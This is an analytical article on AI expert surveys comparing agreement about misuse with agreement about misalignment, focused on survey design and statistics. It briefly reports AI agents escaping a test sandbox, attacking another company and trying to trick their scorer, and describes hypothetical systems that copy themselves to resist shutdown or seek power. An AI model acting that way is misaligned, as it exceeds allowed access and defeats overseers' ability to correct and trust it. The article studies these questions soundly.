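# The gap between expert agreement on AI misuse and on AI misalignment

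## What is being compared, and what would count as a gap?

AI researchers have been surveyed about the future of their field since at least 2009, and newer surveys also cover what could go wrong. Governments have commissioned expert reports on the risks, and scientists have signed public letters about them. People who summarise this material often claim that experts largely agree that people will misuse AI and that AI already does harm, but are split on whether AI systems could escape human control. A recent example from the French press, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, ran under a headline to the effect that researchers mostly fear how people use AI.

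Two survey items show where the claim comes from. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. About half of the respondents (1,345) rated how much concern eleven scenarios each deserve over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. For "AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes", 86% chose substantial or extreme. The share was lower for "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". The paper lists exact shares for the five scenarios that worried respondents most, the lowest of them at 71%, and the scenario about goals is not on that list. It also reports that more than 30% chose substantial or extreme for every scenario, so false information leads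 by at least 15 percentage points and by less than 56.

That appears to be a gap. The definitions of "misuse" and "misalignment" determine whether it is a gap between the two, and the definition of "agreement" determines whether it shows more agreement about false information.

### Misuse, present harm, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI system to deceive, attack, oppress or steal. A scammer who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails is misusing it. Present harm is harm that AI systems already cause in ordinary use, such as biased decisions, false output or loss of privacy. A hiring system that has learned to discriminate by gender causes present harm even if everyone who built and bought it meant well.

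Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless case. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin.

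Loss of control is a hypothetical situation in which one or more AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. An example would be a system that copies itself onto servers its developers cannot reach and keeps running after they try to shut it down.

Misalignment is the route to loss of control that people worry about most, but either can occur without the other. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but threatened nobody. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that humans should have less of it. The system would then be doing what its user wanted, and the loss of control would start as misuse. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems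 too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee. It adds that the field has no standard terminology for these scenarios, so two researchers answering a question about "losing control" may be picturing different events.

Some cases fit two classes at once. In another of the eleven AI Impacts scenarios, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population. This is misuse, because the rulers intend to oppress. But Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans can be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator wants conflicts with the intentions of most of the people it watches, so it could also count as misaligned under their definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and applies the word to companies, whose goals may be misaligned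 with those of the communities they affect.

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into one company, and the agent breaks into a second company to make the job easier. The first break-in is misuse, and the second is misalignment because not even the criminal asked for it. Something similar happened in July 2026. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so that they could trick it. Nobody at OpenAI had a criminal's motive, but here too the agents were given a hacking task and went beyond it. A researcher who cites this incident as a concern could be worried about what people will ask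 agents to do or about what agents will do unasked.

Survey categories can have the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 categories of risk, including AI with dangerous capabilities. According to the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), such capabilities could do mass harm through misuse, through misalignment or by centralising power. Anyone who subtracts a misalignment rating from a misuse rating has to count that category as misuse or misalignment, or leave it out, and this choice may change the size of the gap.

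### Three things "experts agree more" can mean

Greater expert agreement on misuse than on misalignment usually means higher endorsement of misuse concerns. Endorsement is the share of respondents who rate a concern at or above a stated level, such as the 86% who rated false information a substantial or extreme concern. The endorsement gap is the endorsement of a misuse or present-harm concern minus the endorsement of a misalignment concern, in percentage points. The gap depends on the level chosen, since counting only "extreme" ratings would lower both shares, possibly by different amounts.

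Agreement in the everyday sense is closer to low dispersion, meaning that respondents give similar answers to the same question. Read literally, "Experts are split on loss of control" is a claim about dispersion.

When a question has only yes or no answers, the share of respondents who endorse a concern determines the dispersion of their answers. If respondents who endorse the concern score 1 and the rest score 0, the average score equals the share who endorse it, p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Twice the variance is the chance that two respondents picked at random from a large group disagree.

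| Share who endorse the concern | Variance, p(1 − p) | Chance that two respondents disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 42% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 71% | 0.21 | 41% |
| 86% | 0.12 | 24% |

On a yes/no measure, variance is highest when 50% of respondents endorse a concern and falls as the share moves toward 0% or 100%. The share endorsing the scenario about wrongly set goals is somewhere between 30% and 71%, so its variance is at least about 0.21, compared with 0.12 for false information. Respondents were more divided over wrongly set goals, but this follows from the endorsement figures alone, so reporting that experts agree more about one concern adds nothing to reporting that they endorse it more.

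Experts are split on a concern only when the share endorsing it is somewhere near the middle. In the 10% row, where only one expert in ten endorses the concern, experts agree with each other more than they do about false information, but they agree that the concern is unwarranted at that level. Likewise, if 86% endorsed a misuse concern and 14% a misalignment concern, the endorsement gap would be 72 points, but the difference in dispersion would be zero because experts would have reached an equally strong consensus on both.

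On finer scales, the percentage who endorse a view is less closely tied to how widely answers vary. For example, one group might split evenly between "a little concern" and "substantial concern", and another between "no concern" and "extreme concern". If endorsement means at least substantial concern, it is 50% in both groups, but answers in the second are much further apart. Dispersion is therefore worth reporting separately for probabilities and for ratings with several steps, usually as the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) or the interquartile range (the distance spanned by the middle half of the answers).

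A third meaning is that more experts rank the concern at or near the top of their list. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study both rated each risk individually and named their top three. A concern can rank lower even when every expert endorses it. Suppose that 100 experts all rate misuse an extreme concern and misalignment a substantial one. They all agree, and they endorse both concerns, but misuse outranks misalignment on all 100 lists. It would be accurate to report that these experts fear misuse more, but not that they doubt misalignment.

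### What the different kinds of evidence can measure

Closed ratings measure how far respondents endorse each item on a shared list, but they do not show what respondents had in mind when rating it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario might concern people because it seems likely, because it seems disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these. This makes the opening pair hard to interpret. Someone might think deepfakes nearly certain and a catastrophe from wrong goals improbable but immense, and we cannot tell which they would rate higher.

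Probability estimates deal with this by fixing the outcome, so they measure how likely respondents think it is and how much their answers vary. The question may still leave the cause open. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Others gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. The broader wording covers both a terrorist who uses AI to help design a virus and a system that nobody can stop, so an answer to it isn't evidence about either misuse or misalignment separately.

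Saeri and colleagues gathered their estimates by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers. The spread in the final answers is disagreement that remained after the experts had seen each other's reasoning, so it is not directly comparable with the spread among people who each answered a survey alone.

Open-ended questions, which give respondents no list to choose from, measure salience, or how readily a concern comes to mind. They also let respondents make their own distinctions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one of them contrasted "evil AI" with "evil corporations" that use AI unethically, a contrast no rating scale would have captured. But omissions are hard to interpret, because a researcher who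 does not mention misalignment may reject the idea or may just have thought of something else first.

An expert synthesis is a document in which a group of specialists sets out what the research supports. It shows how they judge the evidence, including where they see disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had a writing team of over 30 people, and reviewers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on its drafts. But it contains no count of how many experts hold each view, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. The report's categories also differ from the four above. It places loss of control under "malfunctions", next to everyday unreliability, and leaves bias and privacy to other assessments, so it omits part of what is counted here as present harm.

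Signatures show how many people were willing to sign a particular text. They don't show what share of readers were willing, because nobody records how many people read the text and declined. Signatories also can't endorse only part of the text, and they sign for different reasons. *Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with signatories of the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and several of them had the spread of misinformation in mind. Their signatures are evidence of concern about AI, but not specifically about misalignment.

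### Response rates and framing effects

The response rate, which is the share of the people contacted who replied, matters for every survey figure of this kind. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. It received at least one answer from 2,778 of those, or 15%.

A low response rate leaves room for non-response bias, which arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. If 15% reply and half of them endorse a concern, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on the views of the 85% who didn't reply. Nobody expects such extremes in practice, but the result will be biased if the decision to reply was related to opinions about risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes two ways this could happen. People may not take the survey at all, or they may take it and skip the questions they find silly. Much of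 the error in an endorsement gap cancels if the people who reply are more worried about everything by similar amounts, because both shares rise. But if the survey attracts people with a special interest in misalignment, the gap will look smaller than it is.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked, when its subject stays the same. For example, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for machines to have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others how likely this was within a given number of years. The chance reached 50% after 17 years in answers to the first version and after 34 years in answers to the second.

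It is often harder to tell whether the subject has stayed the same. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the survey's next round, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every *task* was 56 years earlier than the date for automating every *occupation*. The two sound nearly equivalent, and the researchers say they do not know why the answers differ so much.

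The opening pair differs in this way. The scenario about goals ends in a catastrophe, while the one about false information involves only its becoming easier to spread, which most people who have seen a deepfake would accept. It would be fairer to compare the goals scenario with another item on the same list, in which AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The harm is grave in both, and the main remaining difference is whether a person or the AI system itself causes it.

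## What did the AI Impacts surveys find about each concern?

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues added questions about a range of possible harms to the 2023 survey, which is the source of the ratings for false information and wrongly set goals. The same researchers rated eleven scenarios covering misuse, present harm and misalignment on the same scale, which makes the ratings useful for measuring the endorsement gap.

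### Who rated the scenarios, and how

The team contacted people who had published in 2022 at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, whether or not they worked on risk. To keep the survey short, the team gave each respondent a random subset of the questions. The scenarios went to 1,345 people, an argument about misalignment to 1,322, and questions about what AI systems will be like in 2043 to roughly 650.

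Because questions were assigned at random, the 1,345 should hold much the same views as the other respondents. The 95% margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way for a share of 86%, and just under three for a share near 50%.

Respondents rated how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years. Only 2 to 22 people per scenario answered "I don't understand", and the team left those answers out. Only 115 respondents added a concern of their own under "other", and 75% of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern.

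### The eleven scenarios

The table lists the scenarios in the order of the paper's chart, from most to least extreme concern. Some longer descriptions are slightly shortened.

| Place | Scenario | Class | Substantial or extreme concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | Misuse | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | Misuse (disputable) | 79% |
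| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | Misuse | 73% |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | Economic or social change | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses) | Misuse | 73% |
| 6 | Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse, e.g. through discrimination in hiring | Present harm | 33–71% |
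| 7 | A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | Misalignment | 33–71% |
| 8 | People interact with other humans less because they spend more time with AI systems | Economic or social change | 33–71% |
| 9 | Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless | Economic or social change | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | Misalignment | 33–71% |
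| 11 | Near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives | Economic or social change | 33–71% |

The text of the paper gives exact shares for only six scenarios, and only for "substantial" and "extreme" concern combined. These are the five highest shares and the 47% for economic powerlessness, which Grace and colleagues mention when comparing their results with opinion polls. The chart has bars for all four levels of concern but no percentages. AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online, so the missing shares can be calculated exactly. The published statements also limit what those shares could be.

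None of the five scenarios with a range in the table can have passed 71%, because none is in the top five. AI Impacts says in a blog post that at least a third of participants thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, which is a slightly higher lower limit than the 30% in the paper. Grace and colleagues write in the preprint that six scenarios drew this level of concern from more than half of respondents. Five of those are the top five, and economic powerlessness, at 47%, isn't the sixth. So just one of the five scenarios with a range passed half, and the other four fell between a third and a half.

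At most one of the two misalignment scenarios therefore reached a majority, so false information leads at least one of them by 36 points or more and the other by at least 15. Neither lead can be larger than about 53 points.

The chart may rank scenarios by "extreme" answers alone, which would explain why inequality is above dangerous groups even though its combined share is two points lower. If so, every misuse scenario drew at least as many "extreme" answers as either misalignment scenario, and so did bias.

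### Sorting the scenarios

The scenarios about authoritarian rulers and dangerous groups are plainly misuse because each identifies a wrongdoer. The false-information scenario doesn't, but people who make deepfakes usually mean to deceive. A respondent thinking of a chatbot that gets facts wrong would have present harm in mind rather than misuse.

Opinion manipulation is harder to classify, since the AI systems themselves do the manipulating. One respondent might picture a government flooding social media with fake accounts, which is misuse. Another might think of a recommendation algorithm that feeds people outrage because it keeps them watching, which is closer to present harm. A third might imagine an AI system influencing voters for purposes nobody gave it, which would be misalignment.

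Bias is the only clear case of present harm on the list. The remaining four scenarios, about inequality, isolation, economic powerlessness and loss of meaning, describe economic or social changes that could happen even if AI systems work as intended and users mean no harm. Inequality could arguably count as a present harm too, if AI is already making it worse.

These choices give two reasonable ways to measure the gap. The broad definition of misuse includes the first three scenarios in the table and the one about dangerous groups, which have an average endorsement of 78%. The narrow definition includes only the two scenarios with a named wrongdoer, which average 73%. Both ways count the scenarios in seventh and tenth place as misalignment.

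The average for misalignment must be between 33%, if both scenarios are at the minimum, and about 60%, if one is at 71% and the other at 50%. Subtracting these limits from the misuse averages gives the middle row below.

| Cut-off | Gap, broad sorting (points) | Gap, narrow sorting (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any concern | −22 to 67 | −27 to 67 |
| Substantial or extreme | 17 to 44 | 12 to 40 |
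| Extreme only | 0 or more | 0 or more |

These are the widest ranges consistent with the published information, not margins of error. The full dataset would show the exact gap within each range.

At the middle cut-off, misuse leads misalignment however the concerns are sorted. Moving opinion manipulation, at 79%, to misalignment would raise the misalignment average considerably, but misuse would still lead by 11 to 29 points. The basic claim therefore holds for misuse at this cut-off, though a 12-point gap would justify a rather different description of expert opinion than a 44-point gap.

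The gap is much less certain at the other two cut-offs. The paper doesn't report how many people chose "a little" rather than "none", so misalignment could in principle be ahead on "any concern". For "extreme" alone, the order of the chart shows that misalignment isn't ahead, but not how far ahead misuse is.

The claim looks weaker for present harm. Bias ranks only one place above wrongly set goals in the chart, and a majority endorsed at most one of the three scenarios about bias and misalignment. If that one was bias, it leads both misalignment scenarios at the middle cut-off. If it was a misalignment scenario, that scenario leads bias. If none had a majority, between a third and a half of respondents endorsed each, so the three differ by at most about 17 points. The lead is clearer if inequality counts as a present harm, because 71% endorsed that scenario.

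Another possible explanation for the gap is that respondents were separating near dangers from distant ones at least as much as harm by people from harm by AI systems. Four of the bottom five scenarios need AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2023: a powerful system that causes a catastrophe, systems that take over decisions from humans, and two versions of near-full automation. Most of the top six could happen with the technology of the time, and some already had. Economic powerlessness, a distant concern that doesn't require misaligned AI, got only 47%.

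### What "concern" measures

Grace and colleagues caution that concern about a scenario may reflect its likelihood, its severity or both. This caveat affects the misuse and misalignment ratings differently. By October 2023 AI had already made it easier to spread false information, so ratings of that scenario probably reflect mostly how bad respondents thought it was. The scenario about wrongly set goals ends in catastrophe by definition, so respondents mainly had to judge whether it would happen. If they reasoned this way, subtracting one share from the other compares a judgement mostly about severity with one mostly about likelihood.

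The thirty-year limit, which ran to 2053, also matters here, though much less for deepfakes than for catastrophe from a powerful AI system. Respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be automatable only by 2116. Anyone who found the later date more realistic could reasonably have little concern about such a catastrophe before 2053 and still consider it a grave danger afterwards.

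The public is also worried about false information. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered US voters, in which about 80% considered misinformation an important concern, and a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, in which 85% were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes. The wordings differ, but researchers seem to have been about as worried as the public. However, in a separate subset of 671 researchers, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. That question didn't distinguish between concerns, so we can't tell from the answers whether respondents thought the public was wrong about misuse or about misalignment.

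### A fuller measure of opinion on misalignment

Another part of the 2023 survey asked about misalignment directly, and AI Impacts published the results for each level of response. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that human values are very hard to specify, so the goal people give an AI system may not match them. He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

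Russell then says that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system told only to cut a factory's costs might let pollution rise for as long as doing so saved money. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the result may be very bad for them even though the system did what they asked.

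AI Impacts reports how 1,322 respondents answered when asked whether the argument points at an important problem:

| Answer | Share | Share giving this answer or a stronger one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not a real problem | 5% | 100% |
| Not an important problem | 9% | 95% |
| A moderately important problem | 32% | 86% |
| A very important problem | 41% | 54% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 13% | 13% |

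Endorsement of a misalignment concern is therefore 86%, 54% or 13%, depending on where one draws the line. The 86% equals the figure for false information, but this does not show that there is no gap, because the two figures use different thresholds ("moderately important" and "substantial concern") and measure different things (the importance of a research problem and the amount of worry a scenario deserves). Using the 13% to show a large gap is no better justified.

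The answers help with the "any concern" row in the previous table. Only 14% of respondents thought the problem Russell describes was unreal or unimportant, which suggests that few researchers reject the subject altogether. If the same share had no concern about wrongly set goals, 86% would have at least a little, and the share with any concern about false information could be at most 14 points higher. This is only an illustration, because people may accept that a problem is important and still not fear a catastrophe within thirty years.

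Respondents were almost evenly split on how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI. Working on it was rated more or much more valuable by 31%, less or much less valuable by 30%, and about as valuable by 39%. A majority considered the problem very important, but no majority favored giving it priority now. This fits the idea that many researchers see misalignment as a serious issue for later.

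Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% said the same of frequently behaving in ways that surprise humans. These traits needn't be harmful, since an unexpected solution may be a good one, but we would expect to see them if people found it hard to get AI systems to do only what they intended. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Many researchers apparently expect AI systems to be hard to predict but are less convinced that they will seek power, so they may have fewer doubts about misalignment than about whether it would lead to loss of control.

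### How much respondents disagreed

Two randomly chosen respondents would disagree 24% of the time about whether false information deserves "substantial or extreme" concern, and 33% of the time about opinion manipulation. The figure is 39% for both authoritarian rulers and dangerous groups. For the two misalignment scenarios, it is between 41% and 50%, and at least one of them is at 44% or higher.

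Researchers can fairly be called split on misalignment by this measure, which has a maximum of 50%. But they weren't close to unanimous about most of the misuse scenarios either. More than a quarter thought AI-assisted oppression deserved a little concern or none, and more than a quarter thought the same about dangerous groups gaining tools such as engineered viruses. Much of the apparent consensus on misuse comes from a single scenario, the spread of false information.

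We can't tell from the published shares which scenarios divided people more on the full four-step scale. If we score the answers from 0 for no concern to 3 for extreme concern, the standard deviation for false information could be as low as 0.35, if everyone chose one of the two middle answers. It could be as high as about 1.04, if everyone who answered below "substantial" chose "none" and most of the rest chose "extreme". For a scenario that exactly half of respondents rated a substantial or extreme concern, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. These ranges overlap, so respondents' answers might have been further apart on false information than on misalignment, even though they were less evenly split between the two lower answers and the two higher ones.

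On the misalignment question about Russell's argument, 73% of respondents chose "moderately important" or "very important", which are adjacent on the scale, and the middle half of the answers fell within those two options. Only 5% thought the problem wasn't real. Most respondents were in the middle and differed about degree, whereas two opposed camps would have produced peaks near both ends of the scale. A cut-off between "moderately" and "very" important splits respondents 46 to 54, which makes neighbouring opinions look like opposing sides.

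### The 2024 wave

Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated Russell's problem, which concerns misalignment, as more important and harder to solve than respondents did in 2016. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority also rose, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. That question covered research on reducing AI risks in general, so the increase might also reflect worries about misuse. The paper gives no ratings of the eleven scenarios from before 2023, so it shows no comparable trend for them.

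AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. As before, the respondents had published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results, which SMARTmania reports came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts describes the new wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 wave had 1,198 more respondents.

It is unclear whether the team repeated the scenario question. It may have, since AI Impacts reused almost all of its earlier questions in 2023. But in its short description of the 2024 results, AI Impacts mentions only the pace of AI progress and the nature and impacts of AI systems, and SMARTmania reports answers to a question about human extinction or lasting disempowerment. The subtitle calls advanced AI "unsafe", which could equally refer to misuse or misalignment. Without ratings for the individual scenarios, we cannot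 tell whether the gap grew or shrank in the fourteen months after October 2023.

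## How much does the gap depend on how the question is put?

The scenario about wrongly set goals ends in a catastrophe, and its example is a system that develops and uses powerful weapons. The scenario about false information has no stated consequences. If AI Impacts had asked about false information "causing a catastrophe", fewer people might have rated it a substantial or extreme concern, which would have narrowed the gap without changing anyone's view of misalignment.

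### Comparing scenarios of similar severity

Two misuse scenarios on the list are closer in severity to the misalignment ones. In one, AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. This is comparable to the scenario about wrongly set goals, since both involve weapons that could kill many people. In the other, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population. This is comparable to the scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions, since in both people lose power over their own lives.

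| Misuse scenario | Misalignment scenario | Gap in substantial or extreme concern (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False information (86%) | Goals not set right, causing a catastrophe (33–71%) | 15 to 53 |
| Dangerous groups make powerful tools (73%) | Goals not set right, causing a catastrophe (33–71%) | 2 to 40 |
| Authoritarian rulers control their population (73%) | Systems with the wrong goals reduce humans' role (33–71%) | 2 to 40 |

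The ranges are wide because Grace and colleagues give no exact shares for the misalignment scenarios. But at most one of those scenarios reached a majority, so at least one of the two matched gaps is about 23 points or more, and their average is between 12 and 40. A gap of only 2 points in the other pair could easily be sampling error.

False information leads the average of the two misalignment scenarios by 25 to 53 points, depending on the missing shares. Matching replaces 86% with 73%, which takes 13 points off that lead in every case. Choosing graver misuse scenarios therefore removes between a quarter and a half of the lead.

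Grace and colleagues suggest that severe wording can lower concern. Of their respondents, 47% had substantial or extreme concern about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. In polls of the public, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs (YouGov) and 68% about mass unemployment (Harvard CAPS/Harris), while 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Gallup). The researchers think these figures may differ partly because people consider more extreme scenarios less likely. The polls fit that explanation only loosely. Mass unemployment drew more concern than job replacement, though it sounds worse, and the Gallup figure measures how many people expected job losses rather than how many were concerned about them.

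Two of the eleven scenarios allow a cleaner comparison. AI worsening economic inequality concerned 71% of the researchers, 24 points more than economic powerlessness did. Both are economic harms that require neither a wrongdoer nor a misaligned system. The main differences are that powerlessness is more extreme and requires near-full automation first. So concern can be 24 points lower for a more extreme and distant scenario, for reasons unrelated to misuse or misalignment. A difference of that size would account for all of false information's lead over wrongly set goals if the lead is near its minimum of 15 points, and for less than half if it is near 53.

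A more severe outcome can also raise concern, because it gives people more to worry about. The paper's chart, which seems to rank scenarios by "extreme" answers, puts the misalignment scenario that ends in catastrophe seventh and the milder one about humans' role in decisions tenth. We would expect the reverse if naming a catastrophe always lowered concern.

The matched pairs still differ in what has to happen. The dangerous groups only have to make their tools, whereas the misaligned system has to develop weapons, use them and cause a catastrophe. Suppose a respondent sees a 40% chance that AI will help some group make an engineered virus by 2053, and a 25% chance that a group with such a virus would cause a catastrophe. The respondent then gives the scenario AI Impacts wrote a 40% chance, but a catastrophe from misuse only a 10% chance. The 10% is the figure to compare with the probability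 of a catastrophe from misalignment. Many respondents may have imagined the release of the virus anyway, but those who took the wording literally had an easier misuse scenario to endorse.

In the pair about power, the misuse scenario is harsher. "Control their population" means oppression, while "reduce the role of humans in making decisions" could describe something as ordinary as a bank letting software approve loans. But rulers could already use AI for surveillance in 2023, whereas the misalignment scenario depends on AI systems becoming very powerful.

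Neither pair removes the difference between near and distant dangers. To do that, the list would need a present-day misalignment scenario, such as a chatbot that deceives users to get better ratings, or a misuse scenario that depends on AI far more capable than today's.

### Importance and value instead of concern

The survey questions about Stuart Russell's misalignment argument show how much answers depend on the response scale. In the results AI Impacts published, 86% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important and 54% at least very important, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Nearly the same 1,320 people answered both questions about the same argument, yet the shares differ by up to 55 points. That is slightly more than the largest lead false information could have over either misalignment scenario.

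An article could cite any of the three figures as the share of researchers who take misalignment seriously, and each would give readers a very different impression. The variation isn't strictly a framing effect, because the importance of a problem and the value of working on it now are different subjects.

It would be a mistake to subtract any of these figures from the 86% for false information or the 73% for dangerous groups. AI Impacts didn't ask the same questions about a misuse argument, so nobody knows how many of these researchers would call deepfakes a very important problem. The respondents had also just read several sentences arguing for Russell's concern, while each of the eleven scenarios was a single phrase. Reading the argument may have persuaded some people and given others something to object to. Russell also warns only that the solution a system finds "may be highly undesirable",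 which is well short of catastrophe.

The question about value is also harder to interpret because it is comparative. If people rated every problem in AI against the others, we would expect roughly as many "more valuable" answers as "less valuable" ones overall. Russell's problem got almost equal numbers of each, as a problem of average value would. The 69% who didn't rate it more valuable were therefore not necessarily dismissing it. Concern ratings aren't relative in this way, since a respondent can choose "extreme" for all eleven scenarios.

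The value of working on a problem also depends on whether the work is likely to succeed. AI Impacts asked how hard Russell's problem is compared with other problems in AI, and 57% of the 1,274 people who answered said harder or much harder, while 13% said easier or much easier. Someone who is very worried about misalignment but sees no way to make progress with current systems could reasonably call the work less valuable today. Similarly, with misuse, a researcher who rates deepfakes an extreme concern might consider them a job for legislators and the police and see little value in more AI research on them.

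Grace and colleagues also changed the label on these results. In the January 2024 preprint, they reported them as opinions on "the alignment problem". In the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, they call the subject "Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI". The second label is more accurate because Russell's argument is about objectives that leave out something people care about. A researcher could find that argument unconvincing and still worry about another kind of misalignment, such as that of the coin-collecting agent, which learned the wrong goal even though researchers had rewarded the right one.

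AI Impacts ran one wording experiment that put a present harm next to long-term risk. AI Impacts asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave examples of such research. Half saw four examples, including research on long-term existential risks. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.56), and the averages were 0.03 standard deviations apart. Adding a present harm to the examples apparently didn't change support for safety research. But both groups saw the example about existential risk, so the experiment didn't test whether support would have changed without it.

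### Asking for the probability of extinction

In another part of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question.

| Cause given in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
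| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The answers about inability to control AI should not be higher than those about AI advances in general. If humanity goes extinct because people can't control advanced AI systems, then AI advances have caused the extinction, and a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it.

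Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from about 1 to 5.5 points, based on the standard deviations in the preprint (23 points for the general question and 26 for the one about control). The two versions differed in the same direction in 2022, when much smaller groups gave means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

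The medians make the effect look bigger than it is. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The median was 5% when 47% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did, so a shift of about four percentage points doubled the median.

The answers may be higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking what would happen once humans had lost control. The cause and the outcome also overlap, because humans who can't control their most powerful machines may already seem disempowered. AI Impacts didn't test these explanations against each other. Whichever is right, researchers don't appear to find loss of control so far-fetched that mentioning it lowers their estimates.

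However, none of the questions is about misuse, so they can't be used to measure an endorsement gap. AI Impacts would have needed a fourth version with a cause such as "people deliberately using future AI systems to do harm". The figure for misuse can't be estimated as what remains after subtracting the answers about control (19.4%) from the answers about AI advances in general (16.2%), because the result is negative (−3.2%).

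Experts can be asked the same question about different risks. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for the probability of catastrophic outcomes from each of 24 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks. Their threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than extinction (their examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses), and their business-as-usual forecasts covered only 2025 to 2030.

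Without a question about misuse, it is also hard to tell whether researchers are unusually split on loss of control. The middle half of the answers to the question about control spanned 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the general question. But most answers are near zero and can't go below it, so the spread tends to grow with the mean. The standard deviation was about 1.3 times the mean for the question about control and 1.4 times for the general one. Researchers' answers varied widely on both questions, and might have varied widely on a catastrophe caused by misuse too.

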